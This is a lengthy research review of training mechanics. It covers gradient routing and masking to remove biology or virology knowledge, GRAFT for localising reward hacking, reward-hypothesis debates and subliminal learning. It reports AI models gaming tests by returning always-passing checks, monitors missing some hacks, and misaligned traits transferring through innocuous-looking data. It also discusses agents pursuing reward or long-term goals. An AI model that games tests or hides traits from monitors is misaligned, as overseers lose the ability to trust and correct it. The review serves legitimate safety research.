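Gradient routing is naturally compared with data filtering, where the developer discards the forest stories and trains a new model on the rest. Filtering was the method most resistant to retraining on the topic when the researchers had labelled every forest story. When some forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of the topic than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse on the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of routed data.

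In a larger experiment, on a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Ablating these neurons initially raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on a set of hazardous biology texts (by 1.69), so the damage was not specific to virology.

The difference appeared after the researchers repaired the model by fine-tuning it on ordinary text for 32 steps and then retraining it on two of the biology texts. The loss on ordinary text was then only 0.032 above its original value, while the loss on the biology texts was still 0.182 above. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation barely changed the biology result, so the neurons had held information about more than those tokens.

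### Absorption

Gradient routing can beat filtering when labels are missing. This is surprising because unlabelled examples update the whole network, so one would expect the permanent part to learn the topic from them. Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for the effect that prevents this. They propose that labelled examples build useful features in the chosen part, and that these features also help with related unlabelled examples. That would lower the error on the unlabelled examples, which would weaken the training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

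The two-path network can illustrate this. Let path 1 be permanent and path 2 removable, and let all four weights start at 0.1. Suppose labelled examples then train only path 2, raising both its weights to 0.9. It now contributes 0.81 of the target output of 1. The next example has no label, so it updates both paths:

| | No labelled examples first | Labelled examples first |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the unlabelled example | −0.98 | −0.18 |
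| Slope of each path 1 weight | −0.098 | −0.018 |
| Slope of each path 2 weight | −0.098 | −0.162 |
| Path 1's contribution after full training | 0.50 | 0.012 |
| Path 2's contribution after full training | 0.50 | 0.988 |

Path 1 learns less because the error is smaller and because path 2, with its larger weights, receives a larger share of the gradient. If we delete path 2 after training, 1.2% of the behaviour remains instead of 50%.

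The explanation holds only if the removable part is active on unlabelled examples, because otherwise it can't lower the model's error on them. DEMix, one of the methods Cloud and colleagues used for comparison, doesn't meet this condition. It has one expert for forest stories and another for everything else, and only one runs at a time. Unlabelled forest stories went to the general expert, which learned the topic from them. DEMix removed the topic only when every forest story had a label.

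### Removing biology during pretraining

Shilov and colleagues tested selective gradient masking on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer for biology, and divided the articles into three groups:

| Articles | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled biology | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
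| A tenth of the other articles | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| The rest | Whole network | All weights |

The second group trains the model to work without the reserved weights, which reduces the kind of general damage seen in the virology experiment. After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

They compared the result with two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, the researchers worked out how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. A larger percentage therefore means worse performance, and a negative one means better performance than the ordinary model's:

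| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but considerably less than the weak one. It slightly reduced performance on general topics (the paper gives 5 percent in one place and 6 percent in others). The filtered models did better on general topics than an ordinary model because, with the same total compute, more of their training was on general articles.

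The masked model was also slow to relearn biology. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles, the masked and strictly filtered models each took 350 steps to reach an ordinary model's loss on biology, and the weakly filtered model took 325. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through RMU, a standard unlearning method, took 50.

A model that is worse at everything might relearn everything slowly. To rule this out, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with earlier versions of the filtered models that matched the masked model on general topics. The masked model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, though its loss on biology fell faster at first, probably because some of its biology knowledge was easier to recover than the rest.

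Even before its reserved weights were deleted, the strictly masked model also performed no better on biology than an ordinary model trained with 85 percent less compute. Biology articles could train only a small part of the network, which was apparently too small to learn the subject well. When the researchers reserved more neurons and let biology articles update some shared weights, the model matched an ordinary one trained with 30 percent less compute. Deleting the reserved weights then removed slightly less biology knowledge than it had under strict masking.

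### Adapters when labels are missing

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, compared routing with adapters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each MLP for every subject a developer may want to switch off. They trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and on four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They attached the adapters to a frozen model trained only on the general text.

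With complete labels, the two methods performed about equally well, and both nearly matched filtering. So if a developer knows which examples belong to a subject, the simple method is enough in this setting.

GRAM confined training only partially. Examples from a specialist subject always updated that subject's module, but about half the time they also updated the shared weights. Deleting the module still removed most of what the model had learned specifically about the subject.

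When the researchers hid half of the labels, GRAM removed the chosen subjects better than adapters or filtering did. They measured removal by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss on those subjects, so lower is better. GRAM scored 0.60, while adapters and filtering both scored 0.85. Filtering and adapters have to treat unlabelled virology as general text, so the permanent model learns from it. GRAM keeps all its modules active on unlabelled text, so the virology module can learn from it instead.

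GRAM's modules also worked better in combination than adapters did. Virology performance stayed the same when all four modules were active, but activating all four adapters lowered performance in every subject. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why.

### Two adapters in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, so a developer can't sort them in advance. Cloud and colleagues routed gradients in a small agent that learned to reach two kinds of square on a grid, with a separate expert for each. With labels on 5 percent of episodes, their method matched others that had six times as many labels.

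Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to language models. Their method, GRAFT, is meant to remove reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend. They froze the original model and added two adapters of equal size, one to keep and one to remove. Both are active while the model writes its answers. A monitor, which is a program that looks for hacking, then flags some of them:

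- A flagged answer updates only the removable adapter, with its gradient doubled.
- An unflagged answer updates both adapters.

The reward stays the same whether or not the monitor flags an answer. Doubling the gradient compensates for the adapter that doesn't learn, so flagged behaviour is reinforced as strongly as without routing. Adam's rescaling of each step would undo much of this compensation, so Ward and colleagues base the rescaling on the size of the gradient before routing.

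They also adjust the GRPO baseline. Suppose the model writes four answers to a prompt: two flagged hacks and one honest solution, each with a reward of 1, and one wrong answer with a reward of 0. The usual baseline is the average reward, 0.75, which gives the honest solution a multiplier of +0.25 and the wrong answer −0.75. Only these two answers update the adapter that will be kept, so it would mostly learn what to avoid. Leaving the flagged answers out of the average lowers the baseline to 0.5 and changes the multipliers to +0.5 and −0.5.

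The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to return both a solution and the code that tests it, so it could hack by returning a test that always passes. The monitor recognised some hacks and missed others. Ward and colleagues measured hacking where it was possible, and puzzle-solving on a version where it was not:

| Model | Answers that hack | Puzzles solved |
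|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 60.2% |
| Same adapters without routing, one removed | About 22% | About the same as GRAFT |
| GRAFT, one adapter removed | 1.6% | 79.2% |
| GRAFT without the anchor environment, one adapter removed | 0.4% | 77.8% |

Before one of its adapters was removed, the GRAFT model returned trivial tests in up to 38 percent of its answers. The comparison without routing is the important control, because it used the same adapters and also removed one of them. Removing an adapter did not eliminate the hacking unless the flagged answers had trained only that adapter.

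### The anchor environment

The anchor environment is a second training task in which hacking is impossible. For Qwen3-8B, it was a set of programming problems, and only the adapter the developer will keep was active and learning. Both adapters are active during the main task, so without the anchor environment, training would never directly improve the model with only the kept adapter active, which is how the developer intends to use it. Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero for part of their training data for the same reason.

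The anchor environment made no significant difference on the arithmetic puzzle. Training on it alone improved puzzle-solving only slightly, so that training can't explain GRAFT's gain. The anchor environment mattered more in six toy environments with a 135-million-parameter model. Without anchor updates, performance on the intended task fell to almost zero in two of the six and below the original model's in a third.

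These toy experiments used a different kind of anchor. Ward and colleagues kept the same task but penalised flagged answers while only the adapter they planned to keep was active. That adapter received some training against the monitor, so these results are a less pure test of routing.

### How well has absorption been tested?

The effect has reasonably good support. Shilov and colleagues measured it in models trained on English and Spanish stories, where the goal was to remove the knowledge of Spanish. In a 64-million-parameter model, they left a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1 percent had leaked into the permanent weights. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters. But Spanish has many words of its own, which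 should make it easier to separate than most subjects.

The proposed explanation has been tested less. Shilov and colleagues compared the gradients that Spanish and English text produced in a trained model with no masks applied. In the reserved weights, Spanish text produced much larger gradients than English text, relative to the size of those weights. They take this to confirm absorption. But the permanent weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, which fits the explanation less well. The model had also been trained with every Spanish story labelled, so the test shows where gradients from unlabelled text would have gone, but not where a model trained on such text would have learned it.

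Ward and colleagues did not find a strong separation of this kind in exploratory experiments with their toy environments, and they call their evidence for absorption weak. They also distinguish the two effects in the worked example above, using "absorption" only for the removable part's larger share of the gradient and "inoculation" for the effect of the smaller error. A third possible effect applies only to reinforcement learning, where a model that already earns its reward through one hack gets little training pressure to discover others. This seems to have happened with Qwen3-8B, since the hacks that the monitor would have missed never became common. That result therefore provides little evidence about absorption.

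An experiment with fixed training data rules out the third possibility. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recorded solutions to programming tasks, half of which involved hacking, and labelled only a fifth of the hacks. They then prompted the model to hack. With one adapter removed, the GRAFT model hacked on none of the 99 test tasks, while the version without routing hacked on about 80 percent.

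The untrained model hacked on about 30 percent of these tasks, which suggests that GRAFT did more than confine hacking to one adapter. The original weights were frozen, so deleting an adapter can't have removed an ability they already had. The remaining adapter must have learned something that suppresses hacking. It may have learned to counteract the other adapter, which was pushing the model towards hacks while the remaining adapter learned from honest solutions. The experiment had only one training run per method.

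### When confinement fails

Absorption reduces the need for labels but doesn't remove it. The labelled examples have to teach the removable part something that also applies to the unlabelled ones, and Ward and colleagues say GRAFT can fail when they don't. Roland and colleagues hid labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of example.

Useful learning can also end up in the part that the developer deletes. Unflagged answers update both of GRAFT's adapters, so some of the skill they teach may disappear with the removable one. If the model starts hacking in every answer, it has no honest solutions to learn from. GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a simple penalty for flagged answers. In a version of the arithmetic puzzle where only half of the prompts allowed hacking, it did no better than inoculation prompting, in which prompts include a request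 for the bad behaviour during training but not afterwards.

Knowledge that serves several purposes is harder to confine. Much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, and removing one subject can also weaken related ones, as the 38 percent penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment shows. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, though they accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, says that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

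The experiments are also small by current standards. The best evidence that routing might work in larger models comes from Roland and colleagues, who trained GRAM at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap in prediction loss between a model with a subject removed and an ordinary model of the same size grew with scale, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. But the two largest sizes had only one run each, and Roland and colleagues note that in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the removed subjects. They did not measure performance on practical tasks or test whether the separation survives instruction tuning. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its Claude models.

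### Choosing what an example teaches

Gradient routing controls which part of a model learns from a whole example or token. A finer method would control which lessons the model learns from an example. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, gives the example of mathematics solutions written in pirate slang. Ordinary training on these solutions teaches both the mathematics and the slang. Goodfire breaks down the gradient by comparing it with directions that a sparse autoencoder has found, each labelled in plain language. A developer could then keep the changes related to mathematics and reject those related to pirates.

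Developers can try to stop a model from learning pirate slang by removing the directions for pirate slang from the gradient. According to Goodfire, this eventually fails because the slang still lowers the loss, so the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire therefore argues that developers should avoid opposing the gradient. Gradient routing, which Goodfire lists among its influences, follows this principle by letting the model learn the unwanted behaviour, and so lower its loss, in a part of the model that the developer can delete.

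Blocking a direction sometimes works. In the emergent misalignment experiments, removing persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment. The model could still learn the narrow bad advice in its training data without adopting a generally bad character. But when every solution is in pirate slang, the model can't reach a low loss without learning the slang, so blocking one direction only moves the learning elsewhere.

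Goodfire says it has algorithms for choosing among the lessons in an example, but the essay gives few results and doesn't explain how they work. Goodfire also notes that the meaning of a model's directions can drift during training, so their labels may become inaccurate. Gradient routing mostly avoids this problem because developers label the data instead, and those labels stay the same as the network changes.

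## What do explanations of the whole model miss?

Most explanations of training refer to the loss, the behaviour that earned reward, or the goals and character the model now seems to have, and never mention components. These explanations are easier to produce because they don't require looking inside the network, and some of them predict well.

### Loss, selection and character

To explain an ability by score is to say that a model has it because it lowers the loss or raises the reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) examines a well-known example, Richard Sutton's claim that all goals can be described as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. A related hypothesis from 2021, "reward is enough", is that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving that maximisation. Explanations by score predict the direction of training well. Developers who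 reward correct proofs, for example, should expect more of them. These explanations are worse at predicting when and how the change happens, as with the sudden fall in loss that hid three interacting subcircuits.

In an explanation by selection, training favours whatever behaviour scores well, along with whatever produces that behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the fullest statement of this view, attributes a model's decisions to "cognitive patterns", computations that gain influence when the actions they cause earn reward. Suppose developers reward a coding agent for passing tests, and some of the tests are wrong. An agent that tries to pass only the correct tests earns less reward than one that tries to pass them all, so training selects against the behaviour the developers wanted. This prediction is useful and requires no knowledge of the network.

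However, selection often fails to identify a single motivation. According to the essay, an agent could earn the maximum reward because it seeks reward, because it has some long-term goal and needs to be deployed to pursue it, or because it has several narrower drives that together cover the training tasks. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, emphasizes that agents that behave almost identically in training could behave very differently once deployed. The original essay uses what it calls implicit priors to choose among the possibilities, such as habits left by pretraining and a preference for simple or fast computations. It also notes that many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning certain reward hacks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them.

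The remaining kind of explanation appeals to agency or character, such as "the model wants reward" or "training picks a persona". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that avoids unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. Persona accounts predict well how widely a change in behaviour will spread, and emergent misalignment is the best example.

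Explanations of the whole model differ in how much they imply about the network's internals. *The behavioral selection model* uses "motivation" only to summarize inputs and outputs, without claiming that a matching mechanism exists. The persona account began the same way, but became partly a component-level explanation when researchers found directions in activation space and intervened on them.

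### The agent as a single node

Causal diagrams can make explanations that appeal to agency precise. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, of the Causal Incentives Working Group, draw the agent's decision as one node in a graph of its environment. In their example, Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and whether the newspaper has come. He wants green grass, and both the weather and the sprinkler affect how green it is.

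Several predictions follow from the arrows alone:

- The forecast is worth knowing, because it carries information about the weather, which affects the grass. The newspaper is not.
- A good policy will respond to changes in the forecast, and through it to changes in the weather.
- Mr Jones would like to control the weather but can't, because no arrows lead from his decision to it. He has an incentive to control the grass, which lies on a path from his decision to what he wants.

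Researchers have used the same test to analyse user manipulation. If a recommender system's choices affect users' opinions, and those opinions affect its reward, the system has an incentive to change them. Researchers can identify this incentive without understanding the system's internal workings.

Everitt and colleagues note that the diagram shows whether an incentive exists but not how strong it is. They also note that some of the definitions assume the agent would adapt sensibly if its situation changed, and that other agents may adapt too, which complicates the analysis. The diagram is also of limited use for questions about training, because it is the same for every network that makes the same decisions. It can show that manipulation would benefit the agent, but not whether a particular training run will produce manipulation, or in which parts of the network.

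### The argument from equal outputs

There is a short argument that ignoring components loses nothing:

1. The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs.
2. Two networks with the same outputs therefore have the same loss.
3. Training acts on a network only through the loss.
4. Training therefore cannot prefer one mechanism to another that gives the same outputs.

The first two steps are correct for the losses described so far, though some developers add a penalty on large weights, which would make the first step false. The third step is wrong because the value of the loss doesn't determine its slopes. Two networks that give the same outputs now can give different outputs after the same small change to their weights, so their slopes can differ.

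The two-weight chain y = v·u·x shows this. With input x = 1 and target 1, take one step at a learning rate of 0.1 from two different starting points:

| | u = 1, v = 0.5 | u = 5, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss before | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Slope of u | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Slope of v | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Output after | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| Loss after | 0.095 | 0.283 |

Both networks compute y = 0.5x for every input, so no behavioural test could distinguish them. But training on the same example improves one network slightly and makes the other overshoot so far that its loss more than doubles.

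Shorter steps would prevent the overshoot but not the difference. For a very short step, the change in the outputs f is

Δf ≈ −η · JJᵀ · ∂L/∂f

where J is the table of slopes of each output with respect to each weight. The last factor depends only on the outputs, but JJᵀ, known as the neural tangent kernel, depends on the weights. In the chain it equals u² + v², which is 1.25 for the first network and 25.01 for the second, so the second learns about 20 times faster.

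With very short steps, both networks eventually compute y = x, but with different weights, roughly (1.20, 0.83) and (5.00, 0.20). Every slope is then zero, so further training on this task wouldn't change either network. This supports a weaker version of the argument, that the loss doesn't favor one perfect solution over another. Which solution training reaches still depends on the starting weights.

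A defender of explanation by selection can accept this. In the discussion of *The behavioral selection model*, one comment describes biases that don't come from reward. The number of layers in a transformer limits how many steps it can compute in sequence, and gradient descent may separately favour shorter sequences. Adding such biases makes the explanation more accurate, but it then no longer relies on behaviour alone.

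### Scoring whole models

Evolution strategies are a training method that does seem to treat the model as a single unit. The training program makes n copies of the model, adds random noise to all the weights of each copy, and measures each copy's reward. It then moves the original towards the copies that did well:

θ ← θ + (η / nσ) · Σᵢ Rᵢ·εᵢ

Here θ is the full list of weights, εᵢ is the noise in copy i, σ is the size of the noise, and Rᵢ is that copy's reward. The program computes no derivatives.

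The average update is nevertheless close to the gradient. If raising a weight helps, copies in which the noise raised it tend to score higher, so the sum moves that weight up. In the two-weight chain with noise of size 0.01, a step along the average estimate gives outputs of 0.56 and 1.75, the same as backpropagation. Scores for whole models can therefore produce a separate update for each part.

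The main difference is the noise in the estimate. With N weights, a gradient estimate from one pair of opposite perturbations has a squared error of about N times the gradient's squared length. With a billion weights and a thousand pairs, the typical error would be about a thousand times the gradient's length.

The success of evolution strategies on language models is therefore surprising. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful use of the method to fine-tune all the weights of models with billions of parameters. It may work because most of the random error lies in directions that hardly affect the output. Qiu and colleagues describe the method as fundamentally different from reinforcement learning. This is true of the computation, which needs no backpropagation. However, policy-gradient methods also estimate the slope of the expected reward,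 by varying the model's answers instead of its weights.

The two methods differ in more than noise if the perturbations are large. With σ = 0.1, perturbed copies of the first two-weight network have an average loss of 0.131, and those of the second have an average loss of 0.250, although both original networks have a loss of 0.125. Evolution strategies would therefore favour the first network, whose output is less sensitive to changes in its weights. So even a method that scores only whole models can favour one mechanism over another that produces the same outputs. Whether this effect matters at the noise levels used for language models is an empirical question.

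### What does reward reinforce?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the best-known criticism of explanation by reward, argues that reward changes the computations inside a network and need not become something the network pursues. Suppose a person rewards a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later learn that a button triggers the reward, but nothing in its training has made it seek the reward for its own sake. Turner calls a model a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. By this definition, a model that cheats on a coding problem isn't necessarily a reward optimizer, because it may only be trying to pass the tests.

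His reply to the argument from selection is persuasive. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its environment, then selecting for reward selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals whose main aim is genetic fitness. High reward in training is therefore compatible with many goals, as *The behavioral selection model* also concludes.

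It is harder to say what reward does inside the network. The essay originally claimed that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew this as a general claim about policy-gradient methods, and the essay now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

The policy gradient shows why the stronger claim fails. When the model was already nearly certain of a token, the update is almost zero, so even a high reward hardly reinforces the computations that produced the token. When the model was less certain, the update is larger, and it also weakens components that were lowering the token's probability. How much a component changes depends on the gradient with respect to its parameters, which may not match how much the component contributed to the action.

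Turner limits the essay's thesis to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the environment. He accepts that some algorithms, such as value iteration, are guaranteed to find the policy with the most reward, but only under conditions no real agent could meet, such as trying every action in every state. A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* replies that the thesis fails even within its stated limits because of meta-learning. In meta-learning, a network learns to run its own learning algorithm in its activations. If the network sees its past rewards and gets more reward by using them to choose its next actions, training could teach it to pursue reward directly.

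Another difficulty is that a language model may have thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins, because its pretraining text describes reward functions and graders. Turner expected an agent to develop other motives long before it had any such thoughts for training to strengthen, and his essay notes that he had not yet analysed pretrained language models. This possibility weakens his prediction that reward won't become a model's main goal, but not his point that selection for reward doesn't prove that it will.

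A commenter on the essay raises the more basic objection that developers use gradient descent precisely to find policies that earn a lot of reward. This does support predictions about behaviour. If one policy earns more reward than another and training can easily reach both, the higher-reward policy is the safer prediction.

Turner's account describes components, such as a rubbish classifier connected to a grabbing routine, but they are hypothetical. He acknowledges that real gradient updates may not correspond to concepts we can put in words. Testing the account would require finding the components and measuring how reward changed them, which the essay doesn't attempt.

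### What behaviour leaves open

Explaining a system as an agent is most useful in situations that nobody has tested. If we know what the system believes and wants, we should be able to predict what it will do there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate the limits of such predictions when an observer sees only the system's behaviour.

The assumptions are generous. The agent has an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of every action in the training environment, and it always takes the action this model rates best. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and has unlimited data from that environment.

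Their main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In training, 40 percent of patients have good blood pressure whichever treatment they receive. The system will then treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Working through the example gives these figures:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Good result in training, all patients | 40% | 60% |
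| Good blood pressure and a good result | 20% | 40% |
| Good blood pressure and a bad result | 20% | 0% |
| Possible rate of good results with the second drug | 20–80% | 40–100% |
| Rate predicted by one possible internal model | 20% | 80% |
| Rate predicted by another | 80% | 40% |

The ranges are wide because the training data don't show what the second drug would do for the other 60 percent of patients. Both internal models fit everything the observer has seen and lead the system to choose treatment B in training. With the second drug, one still leads it to choose B, but the other leads it to choose A.

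The general result gives an exact condition for when the observer can rule out at least one action in a new environment. Roughly, the new situation has to be common enough in the training data. Behaviour from several environments narrows the range of possible actions further. But if the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any action. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether the agent considers its own decisions fair or harmful.

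These theorems show that the missing information isn't in the training behaviour, however much of it the observer collects. They don't show that looking inside a network would answer the question, because they are about an agent's beliefs, not a network's weights. Testing the agent in the new environment, where that is safe, gives an observation instead of a prediction. The two-weight networks have another kind of hidden difference, because they give the same output for every possible input and differ in behaviour only after further training.

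### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is the best case for whole-model explanation. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to keep only numbers in a strict format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, called the student, on them. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

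The effect also occurred with other animals, with trees, and with code in place of numbers. A student also became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's reasoning about mathematics problems, even though the researchers had kept only correct answers and reasoning that seemed harmless. Neither manual inspection nor language-model classifiers could reliably find the trait in the data.

Someone who knew only the teacher's character and that both models came from the same original could have predicted the student's preference for owls, but examining the numbers would have given no reason to expect it. The shared origin mattered a great deal. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed another GPT-4.1 nano but not a Qwen2.5 model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also affected each other, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to a common starting checkpoint.

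### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains part of this. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, no matter which inputs produced those outputs.

The core of the proof is short. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J hold the slopes of the matched outputs with respect to the weights. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. With a squared-error loss,

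student's step ≈ η · JᵀJΔ

Δ · (student's step) ≈ η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step cannot lead away from the teacher. It leads towards the teacher whenever the teacher's change has any effect on the matched outputs. If the teacher took a single gradient step on some objective, such as a loss that trains it to love owls, then Δ points down the slope of that objective, and the student's step lowers the objective too.

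A network with three weights helps explain this. One weight, u, feeds both a task output z = a·u and an unrelated output h = b·u. The teacher and student both start with u = 0.5, a = 1 and b = 1. Training the teacher's z towards 1 at a learning rate of 0.2 raises its u to 0.6, so its h rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The student then takes one step to match only the teacher's h. This raises the student's u to 0.52, which also moves its z from 0.50 to 0.52, closer to the teacher's target of 1, although the student was never trained on that target.

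If the student has b = −1 instead and everything else is unchanged, it does the task exactly as well as before, but the same training lowers u to 0.28, and z falls with it. Nobody could have predicted this from the student's performance on the task, because the only difference is a weight that the task doesn't use.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger version, an image classifier with extra, untrained outputs. A student trained only to match these extra outputs on images of random noise learns to recognise handwritten digits well above chance. The signal passes through the hidden layers that the extra and ordinary outputs share. Li and colleagues show that too few extra outputs limit how much of the signal can pass, and that random noise works well as input because it activates the hidden layers in many different ways.

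The theorem's guarantee covers only the first small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem does not ensure that a whole training run will continue in the right direction once the teacher has moved far from the shared start. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that the symmetry of the one-step case breaks down over many steps, but they argue that part of it survives and keeps the student moving in the right direction.

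### One direction in the network

Subliminal learning can also be explained at the level of a model's activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction in activation space accounts for most of the effect in two open models. Telling the teacher that it loves cats shifts its activations along this direction, and training the student on numbers the teacher generates shifts the student's activations along nearly the same direction.

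When they removed the direction from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. Resetting the direction to its original value in the trained student removed more than half of the learned behaviour. Adding the student's direction to the untrained model produced the preference.

This would explain how meaningless data can carry a meaningful trait. Shifting activations along the cat direction makes a model talk about cats, but it also has accidental effects on the numbers the model picks. A student with the same weights can reproduce these effects by learning the same shift, which also makes it talk about cats. In a different model, the cat direction has different accidental effects. Blank and colleagues also found that a preference for an animal did not transfer if the animal's direction could not change the original model's preferences,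 as with frogs and giraffes.

Two students with the same favourite animal may still differ internally. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) compared teachers that had a prompt with teachers whose activations the researchers had shifted directly. Students of the shifted teachers closely copied the shift at the layer where the researchers had applied it. Students of the prompted teachers did not, although they learned the preference at least as well. This seems to conflict with Blank and colleagues' finding for prompted teachers, but Hadley and Gultepe used different models. They also took their reference direction from requests to describe each animal, and a prompt to love the animal may have produced a different shift.

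Adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student also made transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This supports the idea that accidental connections carry the signal, since noise should have weakened any meaningful ones.

The trait that transfers may be broader than one preference but narrower than a whole character. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students pick up clusters of similar traits early in training, and that the effects become more specific later.

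### Transfer between different models

A shared start is less essential than the first experiments suggested. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students on number lists, varying what teacher and student had in common. They counted students whose preference for the target animal was higher than in any control student, and measured how far those students exceeded their matched controls:

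| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

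Transfer was statistically detectable in every row, so none of these shared properties is necessary for it. But transfer was usually far weaker between different models, and the medians exclude students that did not beat the controls. Shared starting weights also gave no advantage in the OLMo family when the pretraining data differed.

Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only these frequencies. In the Pythia models, the random lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer, compared with 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. An unrelated model might learn more easily from a frequency pattern than from one that depends on particular weights, but this experiment used teachers and students from the same model.

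Tang and colleagues obtained subliminal learning with plain gradient descent on all the weights, using a much higher learning rate. This also conflicts with the work of Blank and colleagues, who found subliminal learning only when they trained adapters and concluded that it needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam.

The theorem treats the weights as one long vector and names no component, so in that sense it explains the whole network. But its main condition is that teacher and student share weights, and the three-weight example shows that equal performance on a task isn't enough. The teacher's character isn't enough either. Tang and colleagues' teachers made from early Pythia checkpoints had an almost perfect preference for the chosen animal, but little of it reached their students. Subliminal learning is therefore better evidence for explanation by shared weights than for explanation by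 loss, reward or character. It shows that we can sometimes predict how training will affect a whole network without finding any of its circuits, provided we know where its weights came from.
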